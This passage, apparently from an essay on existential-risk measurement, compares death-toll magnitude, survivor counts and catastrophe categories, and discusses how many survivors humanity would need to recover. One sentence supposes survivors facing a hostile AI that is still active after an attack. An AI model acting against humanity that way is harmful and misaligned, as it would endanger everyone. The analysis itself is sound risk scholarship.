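| 1% die | 7.919 | 0.004 | Neither | Below the scale |
| 50% die | 9.618 | 0.30 | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
| 99% die | 9.915 | 2.00 | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe or collapse |
| 8,300 people survive | 9.919 | 6.00 | Catastrophe | Collapse |
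| 1,000 people survive | 9.919 | 6.92 | Extinction | Collapse |
| Nobody survives | 9.919 | No finite value | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone becomes sterile, nobody is killed | None | 0 at first | Neither at first | Extinction |

Magnitude doesn't show how many people survive. The survivor measure does, but almost every past disaster barely changes it. The tournament's classes group an event that kills half of humanity with one that leaves 8,300 survivors. Turchin and Denkenberger's categories distinguish between kinds of loss, but someone has to judge whether civilisation has collapsed.

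Universal sterility, which Schubert and colleagues used in their experiment, would end the species without killing anyone, and most of the measures would not capture it. A child born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100, the tournament's last date, so the population would still be far above 5,000.

### How many survivors would recovery need?

Parfit's argument and the survivor thresholds both depend on whether the people left alive could rebuild, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that survival requires at least about 100 people. If he is right, the tournament's definition of extinction would include populations almost 50 times larger than the minimum needed to survive. But rebuilding an industrial economy is much harder than avoiding extinction, and 100 people could hardly keep a power station running.

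The time needed to regrow the population depends little on the number of survivors. At 1% growth a year, 83 million people would reach 8.3 billion in about 460 years, 5,000 people in about 1,440 years and 100 people in about 1,830. At 0.1%, roughly the average between 500 BC and 1800, each recovery would take about ten times as long. Even the longest, at about 18,000 years, is very short compared with a billion years. The main danger for a smaller group is dying out before it can start growing, since one bad harvest or epidemic could kill everyone.

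History gives some reason to hope that humanity could recover from a 99% loss, which would leave about 83 million people. The world had only about 100 million people in 500 BC, and their descendants industrialised within 2,500 years. Survivors today would also have books, tools and scrap metal. But Turchin and Denkenberger point out that earlier generations have already used the most accessible minerals and fossil fuels. An unstable climate, a lasting new disease or a breakdown of trust could also slow recovery or stop it.

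Where the survivors live may matter as much as how many there are. If a disaster killed 99% of people everywhere, a city of a million would have 10,000 survivors, but a village of 90 would on average have fewer than one. If it instead killed everyone outside one country of 83 million, the death toll and the survivor measure would be the same, but that country would still have its farms, hospitals and government.

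Survivors' prospects also depend on the cause of the disaster. Survivors of an asteroid impact face the damage it left, while survivors of an attack by a hostile AI might also face an opponent that is still active. In that case, 83 million people could have worse prospects than 5,000 survivors of a volcanic eruption.

Turchin and Denkenberger guess that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, and they suggest treating any global catastrophe as having at least a 1% chance of causing extinction. They also quote Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on nuclear winter. He put the chance of no survivors at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than their 1% minimum. Some of the difference may arise because Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly include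 later disasters in their estimates, but none of these figures is based on an observed case.

### A defence of counting only deaths

Richardson designed his scale to compare killings that had already happened, all of which left most of humanity alive. He never meant it to measure what the world lost when people died, so it is somewhat unfair to criticise it for ignoring future generations.

Counting only deaths also has a practical advantage, because people who disagree about population ethics can still agree on a death toll. If they tried to measure lost futures instead, one of them might give extinction a magnitude of 9.92, for the people killed, and another might give it 16, using Bostrom's figure. Evidence about the event itself would not settle that difference. They would also need a value for q to place a near-total loss on the scale, and estimates of q are little better than guesses.

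The defence fails when people use the scale to set priorities. A government that ranked threats by magnitude would treat a disaster with 83 million survivors as equivalent to one with none, and the top bands of the AI severity scales can lead to the same mistake. Parfit may be wrong about how much worse extinction is, but that is a reason to debate the difference rather than remove it by rounding. Reporting the number of survivors next to the magnitude would show the difference without requiring anyone to put a value on the future.
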